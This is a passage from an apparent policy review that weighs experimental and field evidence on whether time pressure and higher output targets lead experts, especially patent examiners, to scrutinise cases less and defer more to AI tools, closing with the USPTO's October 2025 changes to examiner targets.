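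The variant ignores the direction of the change. If the pathologist reacts against the AI and lowers her estimate from 20 percent to 14, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.2, but the variant is 0.14, so she appears to rely on the AI a little. The experiment also had no group that estimated twice without AI. Experts often judge the same slide differently the second time, so some of the changes, including some of the 38 reversals, may be ordinary inconsistency.

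The finding about the size of the errors deserves the most caution. When wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, the final estimate was off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute this to heavier reliance under time pressure. But reliance rose by an average of only 0.06, which can't produce a difference of eight points unless it rose far more in these cases. Each average also comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

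In a companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked for confirmation bias, in which experts accept AI advice because it agrees with their own mistaken view. Time pressure somewhat increased experts' reliance on the AI but seemed to weaken this bias.

### Showing the advice before or after a first judgement

The effect of time pressure may depend on whether people see the advice before or after giving their own answer. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked online participants to choose medicines for sick aliens by working through logical rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its explanation along with the case. Others had to answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of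 the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent.

The researchers measured overreliance as the share of cases in which a person gave the AI's answer when it wasn't the best one. This covers more than accepting wrong answers, since it also includes accepting an adequate medicine when a better one was available. Time pressure came from two on-screen timers, one for the whole session and one suggesting 60 seconds per alien, with no consequence for going over the 60 seconds.

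In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, overreliance was 51 percent without timers and 56 percent with them, which wasn't a significant difference. Part of the reason seems to be that people who had worked through a timed block kept up much the same pace after the timers were gone. If examiners behave similarly, easing a target might not immediately restore careful checking, though five-minute blocks of puzzles are weak evidence for that.

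The second experiment avoided the problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them.

| Order and timing | Seconds per case | Overreliance | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no timers | 76 | 41% | 0.77 |
| Advice first, timers | 41 | 59% | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no timers | 79 | 36% | 0.79 |
| Own answer first, timers | 55 | 44% | 0.76 |

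Without timers, it made no significant difference whether people saw the advice before or after giving their own answer. With timers, people who saw the advice first worked faster and overrelied on it more than people who answered first. Overreliance among people who saw the advice first rose significantly with timers, from 41 to 59 percent, while Swaroop and colleagues call the rise among people who answered first marginal.

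Overreliance rose by 18 points in the advice-first group, but its accuracy score fell by only 0.03, because hurried people accepted good recommendations as well as bad ones. They needed the good ones, since the timers cut the score from 0.66 to 0.51 in the group with no AI. Answering before seeing the AI's advice took an extra 14 seconds per case under time pressure, about a third more, and didn't significantly improve average accuracy. This matters if an independent first judgement is to be used as a safeguard.

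Some participants benefited more than others from answering before they saw the advice. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers split the participants into those who overrelied more and those who overrelied less. On hard cases under time pressure, those who overrelied more scored 55 percent when they saw the advice first and 70 percent when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way. Requiring everyone to answer first would slow down many people who wouldn't benefit from it.

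Two other experiments suggest why order matters. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were better at moving away from an AI recommendation they had seen first. Cao and colleagues always had people give their own answer first, and found that giving them less time to reconsider it usually reduced reliance on the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for emergency medicine providers, suggests that anchoring may explain both results. People start from the first answer they have and stop adjusting it sooner when time is short. On this account, time pressure increases reliance on the AI when people see its answer first, but can help them keep their own answer when they give it first.

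Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the face-matching participants also answered before seeing the advice, and it still changed more of their answers when they had seen the faces only briefly. They had unlimited time for the final answer, though, so the limit on viewing time weakened their first judgement without hurrying their response to the aid. A tool that shows a patent examiner its conclusion before she opens the application is much closer to the advice-first condition.

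### Time limits compared with money at stake

An agency could try to offset time pressure by making mistakes have worse consequences for the examiner. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, compared these two kinds of pressure. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or invented by paid writers. People are typically right 55 percent of the time on this task, barely better than chance. Participants answered, saw the AI's verdict and answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

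Every participant worked under three conditions. In the baseline, a correct answer earned 50 cents. Under payment pressure, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Under time pressure, a correct answer earned 50 cents only if given within 30 seconds. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, some also saw highlighted words that had influenced it, and some saw an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Under payment pressure, people took 40 percent longer over their first answer and 10 percent longer to consider the advice. The checking rule in the previous section predicts this slowdown when the penalty for an error rises. However, accuracy hardly changed, probably because people who can't recognise a fake review don't get much better at it by looking for longer. Most of the extra time also went into forming their own judgement rather than checking the AI's.

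Time pressure had a clearer effect and made people less accurate. Participants under time pressure finished in about 20 seconds on average, compared with 30 in the other conditions, so they rushed even though they had ten seconds left. One of them wrote, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

Haduong and Smith measured how often people corrected a wrong answer by taking good advice from an AI, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was bad. In the group with ChatGPT explanations, time pressure significantly reduced both. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI, but their measurements don't quite show that, because people who simply deferred more would also have taken more of the good advice. People in this group instead became worse at choosing when to follow the AI.

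Later work on stakes gives little reason to expect that penalties will solve the problem. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake tended to defer more to wrong AI recommendations, though this was not a firm result. People who deliberated longer rejected more advice, both wrong and correct. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people asked for AI advice much less often, and were more willing to withhold judgement, when money depended on the answer. Higher stakes may therefore reduce how often people consult a tool without making them better at judging its advice.

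### One hour instead of four

A more recent experiment used time limits long enough to resemble office work. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. Software recorded their keystrokes, clicks and screens.

Since a developer doesn't simply accept or reject an AI's answer, the researchers estimated how much of the work each person had handed over:

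offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Here n is the number of steps the person took, and m is the estimated number an average person would have needed without AI. Someone who takes 12 steps for work that would otherwise need 20 scores 0.4. The average score was significantly higher with the one-hour limit (0.451) than with four hours (0.308). Developers in a hurry also reused AI output more directly and had fewer exchanges with the tool. In general, people with higher scores understood their finished code less well, although a few used the AI to learn and had both a high score and a good understanding of their code.

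The result suggests that time pressure increases reliance, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Padmakumar and colleagues took that effect as already established and used the two time limits to test whether their new score could detect it. If the score had shown no difference, they could have attributed that to a flaw in the score. Simpler measures didn't differ significantly between the groups. AI-written code made up 15 percent of the final code under the short limit and 5 percent under the long one, which could still be chance in a sample of this size. The experiment also didn't plant any errors. It shows that developers handed over more work, and some of that was surely a sensible response to having a quarter of the time.

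### Experiments that found no increase, or a decrease

The clearest contrary result comes from an experiment on luggage screening. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. In half the trials, participants had an aid that was right 85 percent of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. After a glimpse of the whole bag, participants could see only a small window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each image they had looked at.

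Accuracy was 90.4 percent when people had ten seconds and 83.7 percent when they had five. The aid slightly reduced accuracy, from 88.3 percent to 86.3 percent. The two factors did not interact, so the aid's effect on accuracy, response time and the area searched was about the same whether or not people were hurried.

The search records are the closest these experiments come to a direct measure of independent checking. People normally search longest when a bag contains no weapon, because they find nothing that lets them stop. With ten seconds, they uncovered 22.7 percentage points more of the image in these bags than in bags with a weapon, but with five seconds the difference shrank to 16.8 points. The aid had a similar effect, reducing the difference from 22.0 points to 18.0. One participant never searched a weapon-free bag when the aid was available.

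Less time and having an aid each led to less checking, but the shorter limit didn't make people substitute the aid for their own search more than they already did. This is why it helps to test the second and third links of the causal claim separately. The experiment is small, with 21 people in one group and 24 in the other, and could have missed a modest interaction.

Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, used a simulated medical task in which people searched for target letters. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people relied less on automation when time was critical. Hua and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment as evidence of increased reliance, because hurried people with an aid searched the images less. Both descriptions could be accurate if one refers to how often people adopted the aid's answers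 and the other to how much they searched, since someone who runs out of time may look at less of the image and still distrust the aid. Until the measures are matched, the experiment is more useful as a caution about the word "reliance" than as evidence for either side.

Older work mostly suggests the opposite. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, a simulated drone experiment, people depended more on a target-detection aid when they were short of time. Rieger and Manzey (2020) compared highly reliable and less reliable aids in luggage screening, with 4.5 seconds per bag in the tighter condition. Hua and colleagues refer to luggage-screening research in which time pressure increased reliance and hurt the performance of people working alone, but not of people with an aid. Findings conflict even within luggage screening.

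### Why the results differ

The severity of the time limit may matter at the extremes, but it doesn't distinguish the experiments that found greater reliance under time pressure from the one that didn't. Rieger and colleagues suggest that their limit may have been too generous, since earlier studies that found greater reliance had used much stricter ones, but their own numbers make this doubtful. People with ten seconds took about 6.5 seconds to clear a weapon-free bag correctly, so a five-second limit forced them to hurry, and it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points. In the face-matching experiment, cutting the viewing time from ten seconds to two lowered unaided accuracy by only 4.8 points, and reliance still rose. The pathologists' countdown barely hurt their unaided estimates, and their reliance rose too.

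The aid's accuracy relative to the person's explains the results better. In the luggage experiment, unaided people were right 88 percent of the time and the aid 85 percent, so people had no reason to rely on it. In face matching, the aid was 27 points more accurate than the average participant. In the alien puzzles, the AI scored 0.70, while people working alone scored 0.66 without time pressure and 0.51 with it. Time pressure therefore made the AI much more useful, and people relied on it more. The failed face-matching experiment also fits this explanation, because its participants were already good at the task.

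If this explanation is right, a shorter deadline increases reliance when it makes an examiner less accurate than the tool, or makes her believe she is. Reliance should then rise most on the difficult parts of a case, where losing time harms her judgement most. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known. It also fits the hotel-review experiment poorly, because hurried participants there got worse at using advice that was no more accurate than a coin toss, and they had not been told how accurate it was.

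The time needed to use an aid may also affect how much people rely on it. In the luggage experiment, a green or red signal appeared before the bag did, so reading it took no time away from the search. The time needed to consult the aid therefore can't explain why reliance didn't rise. It could explain why Cao and colleagues found that people used advice less when they had less time to reconsider. It might also explain why ChatGPT's explanations, which were several sentences long, helped unhurried participants with the hotel reviews but lost much of their benefit under the 30-second limit.

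This suggests that time pressure could make patent examiners rely less on some tools and more on others. A hurried examiner may ignore a list of 50 similar documents because it is useful only if she opens them. But she may accept a finished draft rejection without much reading, because otherwise it wouldn't save her time. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of output under the same time limit.

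### How closely the experiments resemble an examiner's work

| Experiment | People and task | Time limits | Accuracy of the aid | Effect of less time on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | 129 lay people matching faces | 2, 5 or 10 seconds' viewing | 92.3% | More changed answers; no significant rise in accepted errors |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology experts estimating tumour cells | 10 seconds or none | About half of readings highly accurate | Up from 0.48 to 0.54; harmful reversals stayed at 7% |
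| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 lay people solving puzzles | Suggested 60 seconds or none | Score of 0.70 | Overreliance up from 41% to 59% when advice came first |
| Haduong and Smith | 302 lay people judging hotel reviews | 30 seconds or none | 50% of advice shown | Worse choice of when to follow advice |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 40 developers building web applications | 1 or 4 hours | Not controlled | More work handed to AI; simpler measures not significant |
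| Rieger and colleagues | 45 novices searching luggage images | 5 or 10 seconds | 85% | No interaction with the aid |
| Rieger and Manzey | Simulated medical search for letters | Tighter or looser | Highly reliable, by a later account | Later papers disagree on the direction |

Only the developers worked for hours. The other participants made judgements that took seconds or about a minute, and most of them could check the advice just as quickly. A patent examiner may need an afternoon to check whether a tool has missed something, so skipping the check saves her far more time. The temptation to skip it is probably stronger than in the laboratory, but nobody can estimate how much stronger from experiments with a ten-second countdown.

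None of the participants in these experiments had an output target, which an examiner can meet by hurrying through easy cases to save time for hard ones. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that clinical time pressure usually comes from the number of cases rather than a time limit on each one. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which an overall time allowance did more damage than a limit on each trial, and suggest testing whether the same is true for face recognition. Swaroop and colleagues displayed both kinds of timer, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

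The personal consequences were also small. A slow worker in the hotel experiment lost 50 cents, whereas a patent examiner who misses her target may lose a bonus or, she fears, her job. Participants also had no professional reputation to protect and no applicant who would suffer from their mistakes. Pressure to meet a target could make examiners defer to AI more than the participants did, while concern about mistakes could make them defer less, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger in a real office.

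Professional experience is the one difference for which there is some direct evidence. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience, such as from 5–10 years to 10–15, was associated with a 0.06 fall in reliance, as large as the rise caused by the countdown. Results from lay people may therefore overstate how much experienced examiners would rely on AI, at least at first. But the pathologists used the AI on 20 images in a single session, and it was often visibly wrong. An examiner might use a much better tool every day for years and see few errors to remind her to check it.

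## What happened when examiners and inspectors had less time, before AI tools

Participants in the laboratory experiments had no caseload to get through. Other researchers have studied officials who did, using the records of a patent office, a drug regulator and local food inspectors. They tested the first two links of the causal claim together, by examining whether officials scrutinize a case less thoroughly when they have less time for it. They did not study AI, so their results can't show whether hurried officials defer to a tool.

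### A promotion that takes hours away

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed the same examiners as they rose through the American patent office. Comparing busy examiners with less busy ones would have proved little, because the two groups usually differ in other ways too. The office expects senior examiners to work faster, so each promotion cuts the hours it allots per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Between grades GS-7 and GS-14 on the federal pay scale, the allotment fell from 19.7 hours to 10.2 in compound tools, one of the simplest fields, and from 45.1 to 23.4 in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex.

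The data covered 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012, and about 9,000 examiners. Frakes and Wasserman matched the applications to staff rosters that they obtained through freedom of information requests. In its simplest form, their model is

chance of a grant = examiner's usual rate + effect of the year + effect of her grade

The first term removes lasting differences between examiners, such as one being more generous than another. The grade term then measures how the same examiner's decisions change after a promotion. A second version of the model adds each examiner's years of experience. It can separate the effect of experience from the effect of grade because examiners aren't promoted on a fixed timetable, and many stay at one grade for years.

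The design also requires that promoted examiners don't receive applications for better inventions. Former supervisors told Frakes and Wasserman that supervisors assign applications within a technology group more or less at random. The researchers also checked whether the applicant had already filed in Europe and Japan and whether it was a large organisation, since an examiner can't influence either. Neither changed much as examiners were promoted.

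### Less search and more grants

| Measure | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14 | Same change, allowing for experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 points | +10.3 points |
| Obviousness as a share of rejection grounds | 45.4% | −5.0 points | −4.6 points |
| Examiner's share of the prior art cited in granted patents | 54.6% | −5.1 points | −2.0 points |
| Granted patents that Europe and Japan both allowed | 44.2% | not reported | −7.0 points |

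Frakes and Wasserman measure search effort by the share of a patent's cited documents that came from the examiner rather than the applicant. They acknowledge that this measure is crude. It exists only for granted patents, and it doesn't show how many documents the examiner opened. The fall is also small, at 2 points after allowing for experience.

Rejections give a better idea of what examiners stopped doing. Rejections for obviousness fell the most after promotion, while the other kinds mostly levelled out. An examiner needs one earlier document that covers a claim to reject it as not new, but to reject it as obvious, she usually has to find earlier documents that together cover it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them.

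Grants rose because the law requires the office to grant a patent unless it can give a reason to refuse. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason is therefore supposed to allow the application, which is also quicker than writing even a weak rejection.

Examiners who grant more patents may still be granting them correctly. Frakes and Wasserman couldn't re-examine the patents, so they checked the foreign outcomes of 172,103 American patents whose inventors had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were about 16 percent less likely to be granted in both places than those granted by GS-7 examiners. If an examiner grants more patents and the average quality falls, the additional patents are probably worse than the rest. Some of them may still be valid, since foreign examiners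 also make mistakes.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

### Whether the lost hours were the cause

A promotion raises an examiner's pay as well as reducing her time, but grant rates don't climb when examiners get raises within a grade. At GS-14, the grant rate jumps on promotion and then drifts down, and is more than 5 points lower by the ninth year. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually learn to build rejections faster, and that each promotion interrupts this by taking away some of the time they need. Earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, discussed on the patent law blog Written Description (2014), found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. Once grade is accounted for, however, grant rates rise in the first few years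 and then fall.

Reduced supervision is harder to rule out as an explanation. The last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their own work, so they lose time and oversight together. Under the checking rule from the theory section, both changes reduce checking, because an hour becomes more valuable to the examiner and the chance of detection falls. Frakes and Wasserman reply that grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in oversight, and that examiners who were merely shirking would have no special reason to neglect obviousness. The evidence from earlier promotions is strong, although supervisors may informally relax their oversight before the last two. The argument about obviousness is weaker, because an examiner who expects no review might well drop the most laborious task first.

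*Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, a working paper on drug patents by Frakes and Wasserman (2020), offers better evidence that time itself matters. In February 2010 the patent office gave every examiner two more hours per application, with no promotion involved. Patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how a patient takes them, then did better on the paper's measures of validity. But the office also changed how it appraised examiners and credited their work that year, so the extra hours may not explain all of the improvement.

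The same paper found that after a promotion, the share of an examiner's secondary drug patents that Europe also allowed fell by roughly 10 percentage points. It found no such fall for patents on active ingredients. A chemical structure is comparatively easy to search for, so an examiner with a few hours less can still do the search. Time limits seem to do the most damage when the search is difficult.

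All of these estimates are based on the hours the office allots, not the hours examiners work. If examiners make up some of the shortfall with unpaid work, as many told GAO they do, a cut in the hours they actually work would have a larger effect than the estimates suggest.

### Whether more hours would pay for themselves

Frakes and Wasserman concluded in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) that giving examiners more time to prevent bad patents would save more than it costs. Lemley had argued the opposite in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2001), reasoning that most patents sit unused, so it is cheaper to let the courts examine the few that matter. He had to guess several of the numbers, and Frakes and Wasserman replaced those guesses with estimates.

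They estimated the cost of doubling every examiner's hours. In their simulation, the office grants 27 percent fewer patents, and the number of times a patent ends up in a federal lawsuit falls by 44 percent.

| Effect of doubling examination time | Per year |
|---|---|
| Cost of additional examiner hours | $660 million |
| Saving on federal lawsuits | $491 million |
| Saving on challenges at the office's appeal board | $112 million |
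| Saving on applicants' attorneys | $301 million |
| Total savings | $904 million |

Savings on lawsuits and board challenges come to $603 million, which is less than the cost, so the conclusion depends on applicants also spending less on attorneys. Frakes and Wasserman predict that they would, because examiners with more time would need 0.56 fewer rounds of review per application. In a review of the article on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, the reviewer asks whether more time would have that effect, whether the office could hire enough good examiners, and whether changes seen around promotions would hold for all examiners. Doubling a GS-14 examiner's time would give her roughly the hours she had at GS-7, but doubling a GS-7 examiner's time would go well beyond anything in the data.

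Two less favourable assumptions would together erase the gain, though either alone would leave some of it. The main estimate multiplies salaries by 2.04 to cover benefits and overheads. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, also try 2.5, which would raise the cost to about $810 million. Discounting future legal savings at 7 percent a year instead of 3 would lower total savings to about $803 million. But the savings exclude what invalid patents cost consumers and competing inventors. Those costs are hard to measure but could easily be larger than the shortfall.

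Some critics dispute that the office issues many bad patents. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) includes the complaint that patent challenges are "rigged to ignore the presumption of validity". If so, losing a challenge is poor evidence that a patent was bad. This doesn't affect the legal bills in the calculation, because the parties pay them whoever deserves to win. But if extra scrutiny also stopped some good patents, the estimate leaves out the loss to their inventors.

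### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Review deadlines may affect scrutiny differently from output targets, and the main evidence on them comes from drug review. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and in return has committed to deciding most applications within a set time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that after this change approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time.

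The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and a ratio of 1 means the two groups have equal odds. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the ratio was 5.5 for later withdrawal on safety grounds, 4.4 for a new warning of the most serious kind, and 3.3 for the manufacturer discontinuing at least one dosage form. The 95 percent confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with anything from a slight increase in the odds to a very large one.

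With counts this small, the odds ratio is very sensitive to errors in the data. If companies withdrew 5 of 100 drugs approved near a deadline and 1 of 100 others, the odds ratio would be about 5.2. If one of those five drugs actually belonged in the other group, the counts would become 4 and 2 and the ratio would drop to about 2.

Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA then wrote to the journal that the dataset contained errors and that the agency's records didn't support the paper's conclusion. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data but maintained that drugs approved just before deadlines had more safety problems. The original odds ratios are therefore a poor guide to the size of any effect, though people still quote them.

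Later studies have mostly found a link too. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and serious warnings. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017), by a separate team, examined 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). This estimate is much smaller than the 2008 figures and more believable.

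Drugs with troubling evidence take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided as the deadline approaches. They might have caused more problems however long the FDA took, so the link between approval near the deadline and later safety problems still doesn't show that reviewers cut corners. Downing and colleagues also found that products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest. That could be because they were easier cases, since haste would hardly make drugs safer.

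Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid the difficulty by looking at dates unrelated to any particular drug. Approvals in several countries surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and drugs approved in these surges later have more reported adverse effects. Regulators can still choose which files to finish before a holiday, so drugs aren't randomly assigned to these dates. Together, the studies make it fairly likely that drugs approved near a deadline cause more harm later. It is still unknown how much of that harm more review time would prevent.

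### Food inspections late in the working day

Food-safety inspectors visit several kitchens or shops a day and record violations at each. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed about 12,000 inspections in parts of Alaska, Illinois and New Jersey, allowing for differences between inspectors and between establishments. Inspectors cited about 4 percent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5 percent fewer when the visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time.

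The second result is closer to an effect of time pressure. The first could be due to tiredness, which a lower target wouldn't reduce unless inspectors then made fewer visits. Either way, the kitchens were presumably no cleaner in the afternoon, so the inspectors were probably missing violations or choosing not to report them.

The order of visits also mattered because inspectors cited more violations when the previous place they inspected had poor or worsening compliance. Ibanez and Toffel estimate from their model that inspectors would cite 11 percent more violations if this effect doubled and the effects of the time of day disappeared, but no agency has tried this. Still, the inspectors' decisions shifted with their schedules even though nobody had changed the rules or set them a new target.

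### When the patent office gave examiners more time

Giving examiners more time should increase scrutiny if time pressure reduces it. The patent office reviewed its time allowances in 2019 and raised them by about 9 percent on average, or less than two hours for a typical application, according to GAO's 2025 audit. The office's quality reviewers then found fewer office actions that broke at least one of the legal requirements for patents. The count fell 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal year 2023.

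These are raw counts of errors in a sample. Reviewers check about 12,000 office actions a year, roughly 1 percent of the total. If they checked that many in both years, the noncompliant share fell from about 23 percent to 17 percent. This seems to be a real improvement by the office's own measure, but for several reasons it is not an estimate of what the extra time achieved.

The comparison starts the year after the office reconsidered its time allowances, so it has no clear measurement from before then. The new policy applied to every examiner, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. In fiscal year 2021 the office also rewrote examiners' appraisals to put more weight on quality, and by September 2023 examiners had run more than 1.3 million queries with new AI search features. Any of these changes, or a different mix of applications, could have reduced errors.

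The quality reviews are biased toward compliance. GAO found 41 completed reviews whose outcomes managers had later changed, 39 of them from noncompliant to compliant. Office policy generally prevents changes from compliant to noncompliant. This is a bad way to measure quality, but 39 reversals over more than three years can't account for a drop of 724 in the annual count.

GAO concluded that the office had not rigorously evaluated the effect of examination time on compliance, partly because it had never set a quality goal for the increase. If less than two hours of extra time had caused the 27 percent fall, the effect would be large for so little time, which fits poorly with officials' view that extra time brings diminishing returns. Examiners also continued to say that they didn't have enough time. The 2019 increase is therefore consistent with the promotion studies but adds little to them.

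### From less search to more deference

Naito generalises from the promotion study that reviewers become more lenient and less reliable when they have less time for each item. The patent and food evidence supports this, but leniency may be particular to those jobs, because an inspector who stops looking cites no violations and an examiner who finds no reason to refuse a patent must grant it. An adjudicator who runs out of time may be more likely to refuse a benefit if the claimant has to prove that she qualifies. Even patent examiners don't always become more lenient when rushed. Jotwell describes other work by Frakes and Wasserman in which examiners near a deadline often wrote rushed, poor rejections.

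Hurried officials seem to choose whichever acceptable decision takes the least work, and an AI tool can change which decision that is. Before AI, a rejection for obviousness took hours of searching and writing. If a tool drafts one in a minute, signing it may become as easy as allowing the application. Time pressure could then lead to more wrongful rejections instead of more wrongful grants, so past grant rates don't reliably predict the mistakes examiners will make with AI.

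Inferring more deference from less searching also requires evidence of what examiners do with an AI tool's output. The promotion studies can't show whether hurried examiners accept a tool's list of documents or ignore it, because the examiners in them had no such list. The laboratory experiments offer some evidence, but their tasks were much shorter.

More hopefully, a search tool may help most where examiners were already cutting their searches short. GAO describes an internal patent office study of patents challenged at the appeal board, which found that in most cases the examiner had never seen the prior art the challenger used. If a tool shows an examiner just some of that prior art, she may make fewer mistakes than before, even if she accepts the rest of its results without checking them.

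Frakes and Wasserman's drug-patent paper suggests that a ready-made search protected examiners from some of the effects of losing time. European examiners write search reports on the same inventions, and American examiners can sometimes read one before deciding. Promotion, which cut examiners' time, did more damage where no such report was likely to be available.

But the researchers judged American patents by whether Europe allowed them. An American examiner who copied the European report would agree with Europe more often, whether or not the report was right. We would therefore expect the same result whether the report improved her decisions or she deferred to it. The European report also came from a trained person with more time to search, and an AI list may not be as good.

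The patent office could investigate this by repeating the promotion study on applications examined since Similarity Search became compulsory. It would need experienced examiners with plenty of time to re-examine a random sample without seeing the tool's results. If promotions now led to fewer wrongful grants than they used to, the tool would probably be doing some of the searching that promoted examiners no longer have time to do. Records of which documents examiners opened would show whether they were also checking less. Examiners could be deferring more to the tool and still making fewer mistakes.

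## Higher output targets and AI tools at the United States patent office

The American patent office raised its examiners' output targets in October 2025 and gave them several new AI tools over the following year. It is therefore a natural place to test the last link of the causal claim, that agencies raise targets because AI saves time. But the targets rose before most of the tools arrived, and for the most senior examiners they rose by more than the official change from 95 to 100 percent.

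### How the office calculates a target

The slides for a public session that month, USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), describe the system. Each technology has an expectancy, the hours the office allots to an application before it adjusts for the examiner's grade. The lowest is about 19 hours and the highest about 35. Each grade has a factor, which is 0.55 for a GS-5 examiner, 1 for a GS-12 and, since October 2025, 1.45 for a GS-15. The hours an examiner gets are

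hours per application = expectancy ÷ grade factor

This formula fits figures from other sources. In GAO's fishing-lure example, one examiner gets 16.6 hours and a junior colleague gets 30.2, which is 16.6 ÷ 0.55. In Frakes and Wasserman's promotion study, the GS-7 and GS-14 allotments also differ by the ratio of the two grades' factors. GAO's 16.6 hours is below the minimum expectancy in the slides, so it may come from an older schedule.

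An application is worth two counts. The examiner earns 1.25 counts for the first office action and up to 0.5 for each later one. For a GS-12 examiner with a 20-hour expectancy, one count is worth 10 hours and a first action 12.5. The office scores an examiner's output by dividing the hours earned this way by the hours available for examining, which exclude leave, holidays and training. In fiscal year 2025, examining took up about 77 percent of an 80-hour two-week period, or 62 hours.

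Suppose that in one fortnight she finishes four first actions and two later actions worth half a count each. She earns six counts, or 60 hours, and scores 97 percent. The threshold for a "fully successful" rating was 95 percent until October 2025 and is now 100 percent, so keeping up this rate all year would make her "marginal".

### Who lost time in October 2025

The office changed the rating bands for all examiners and raised the grade factor from 1.35 to 1.45 for GS-15 examiners only. The table shows the hours per application at the lowest "fully successful" score, for an expectancy of 20 hours.

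| Grade | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-5 | 38.3 | 36.4 | −5% |
| GS-12 | 21.1 | 20.0 | −5% |
| GS-14 with full signing authority | 15.6 | 14.8 | −5% |
| GS-15 | 15.6 | 13.8 | −12% |

For most grades, the 5 percent cut affects only examiners who were working near the bottom of the old band. A GS-12 examiner who already scored 100 percent can carry on as before, and the top rating, "outstanding", still starts at 110 percent.

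GS-15 examiners lost time whatever their pace. An examiner who used to score 95 percent and still finishes the same number of cases now scores 88 percent. Her rating drops two levels to "unacceptable", which the office gives to any score below 90. To be rated fully successful again, she must finish about 13 percent more cases, or roughly one extra application a month at this expectancy. JD Supra notes that the office raised the standard without raising pay.

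A 12 percent cut is similar in size to the cut that came with each promotion in Frakes and Wasserman's study, and examiners searched less and granted more patents after those promotions. GS-15 examiners may cope better because they have more experience and the cut doesn't coincide with new responsibilities. But they can also issue actions without a colleague's approval.

The office also reduced examiners' freedom to move time between cases. Examiners used to have about three months of work available and now have about two. They must also examine their oldest case every two weeks. An examiner can still save time on easy applications and use it on hard ones, but she has fewer applications to choose from.

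### Less credit when another office has already examined the claims

Another change made in October 2025 may better show what could happen with AI. Under the Patent Prosecution Highway, an applicant whose claims a foreign patent office has found allowable can ask for faster examination in the United States. The American examiner used to earn 2.0 counts for such a case, the same as for any other, and now earns 1.5. A GS-15 examiner with a 20-hour expectancy therefore gets 10.3 hours for the case. Together with the higher target, the change has cut her time by a third.

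These cases are about 1.8 percent of filings, or 8,500 a year, so few examiners will notice much difference in their totals. Still, this is a clear example of an agency allowing less time for a decision because someone else's findings already exist.

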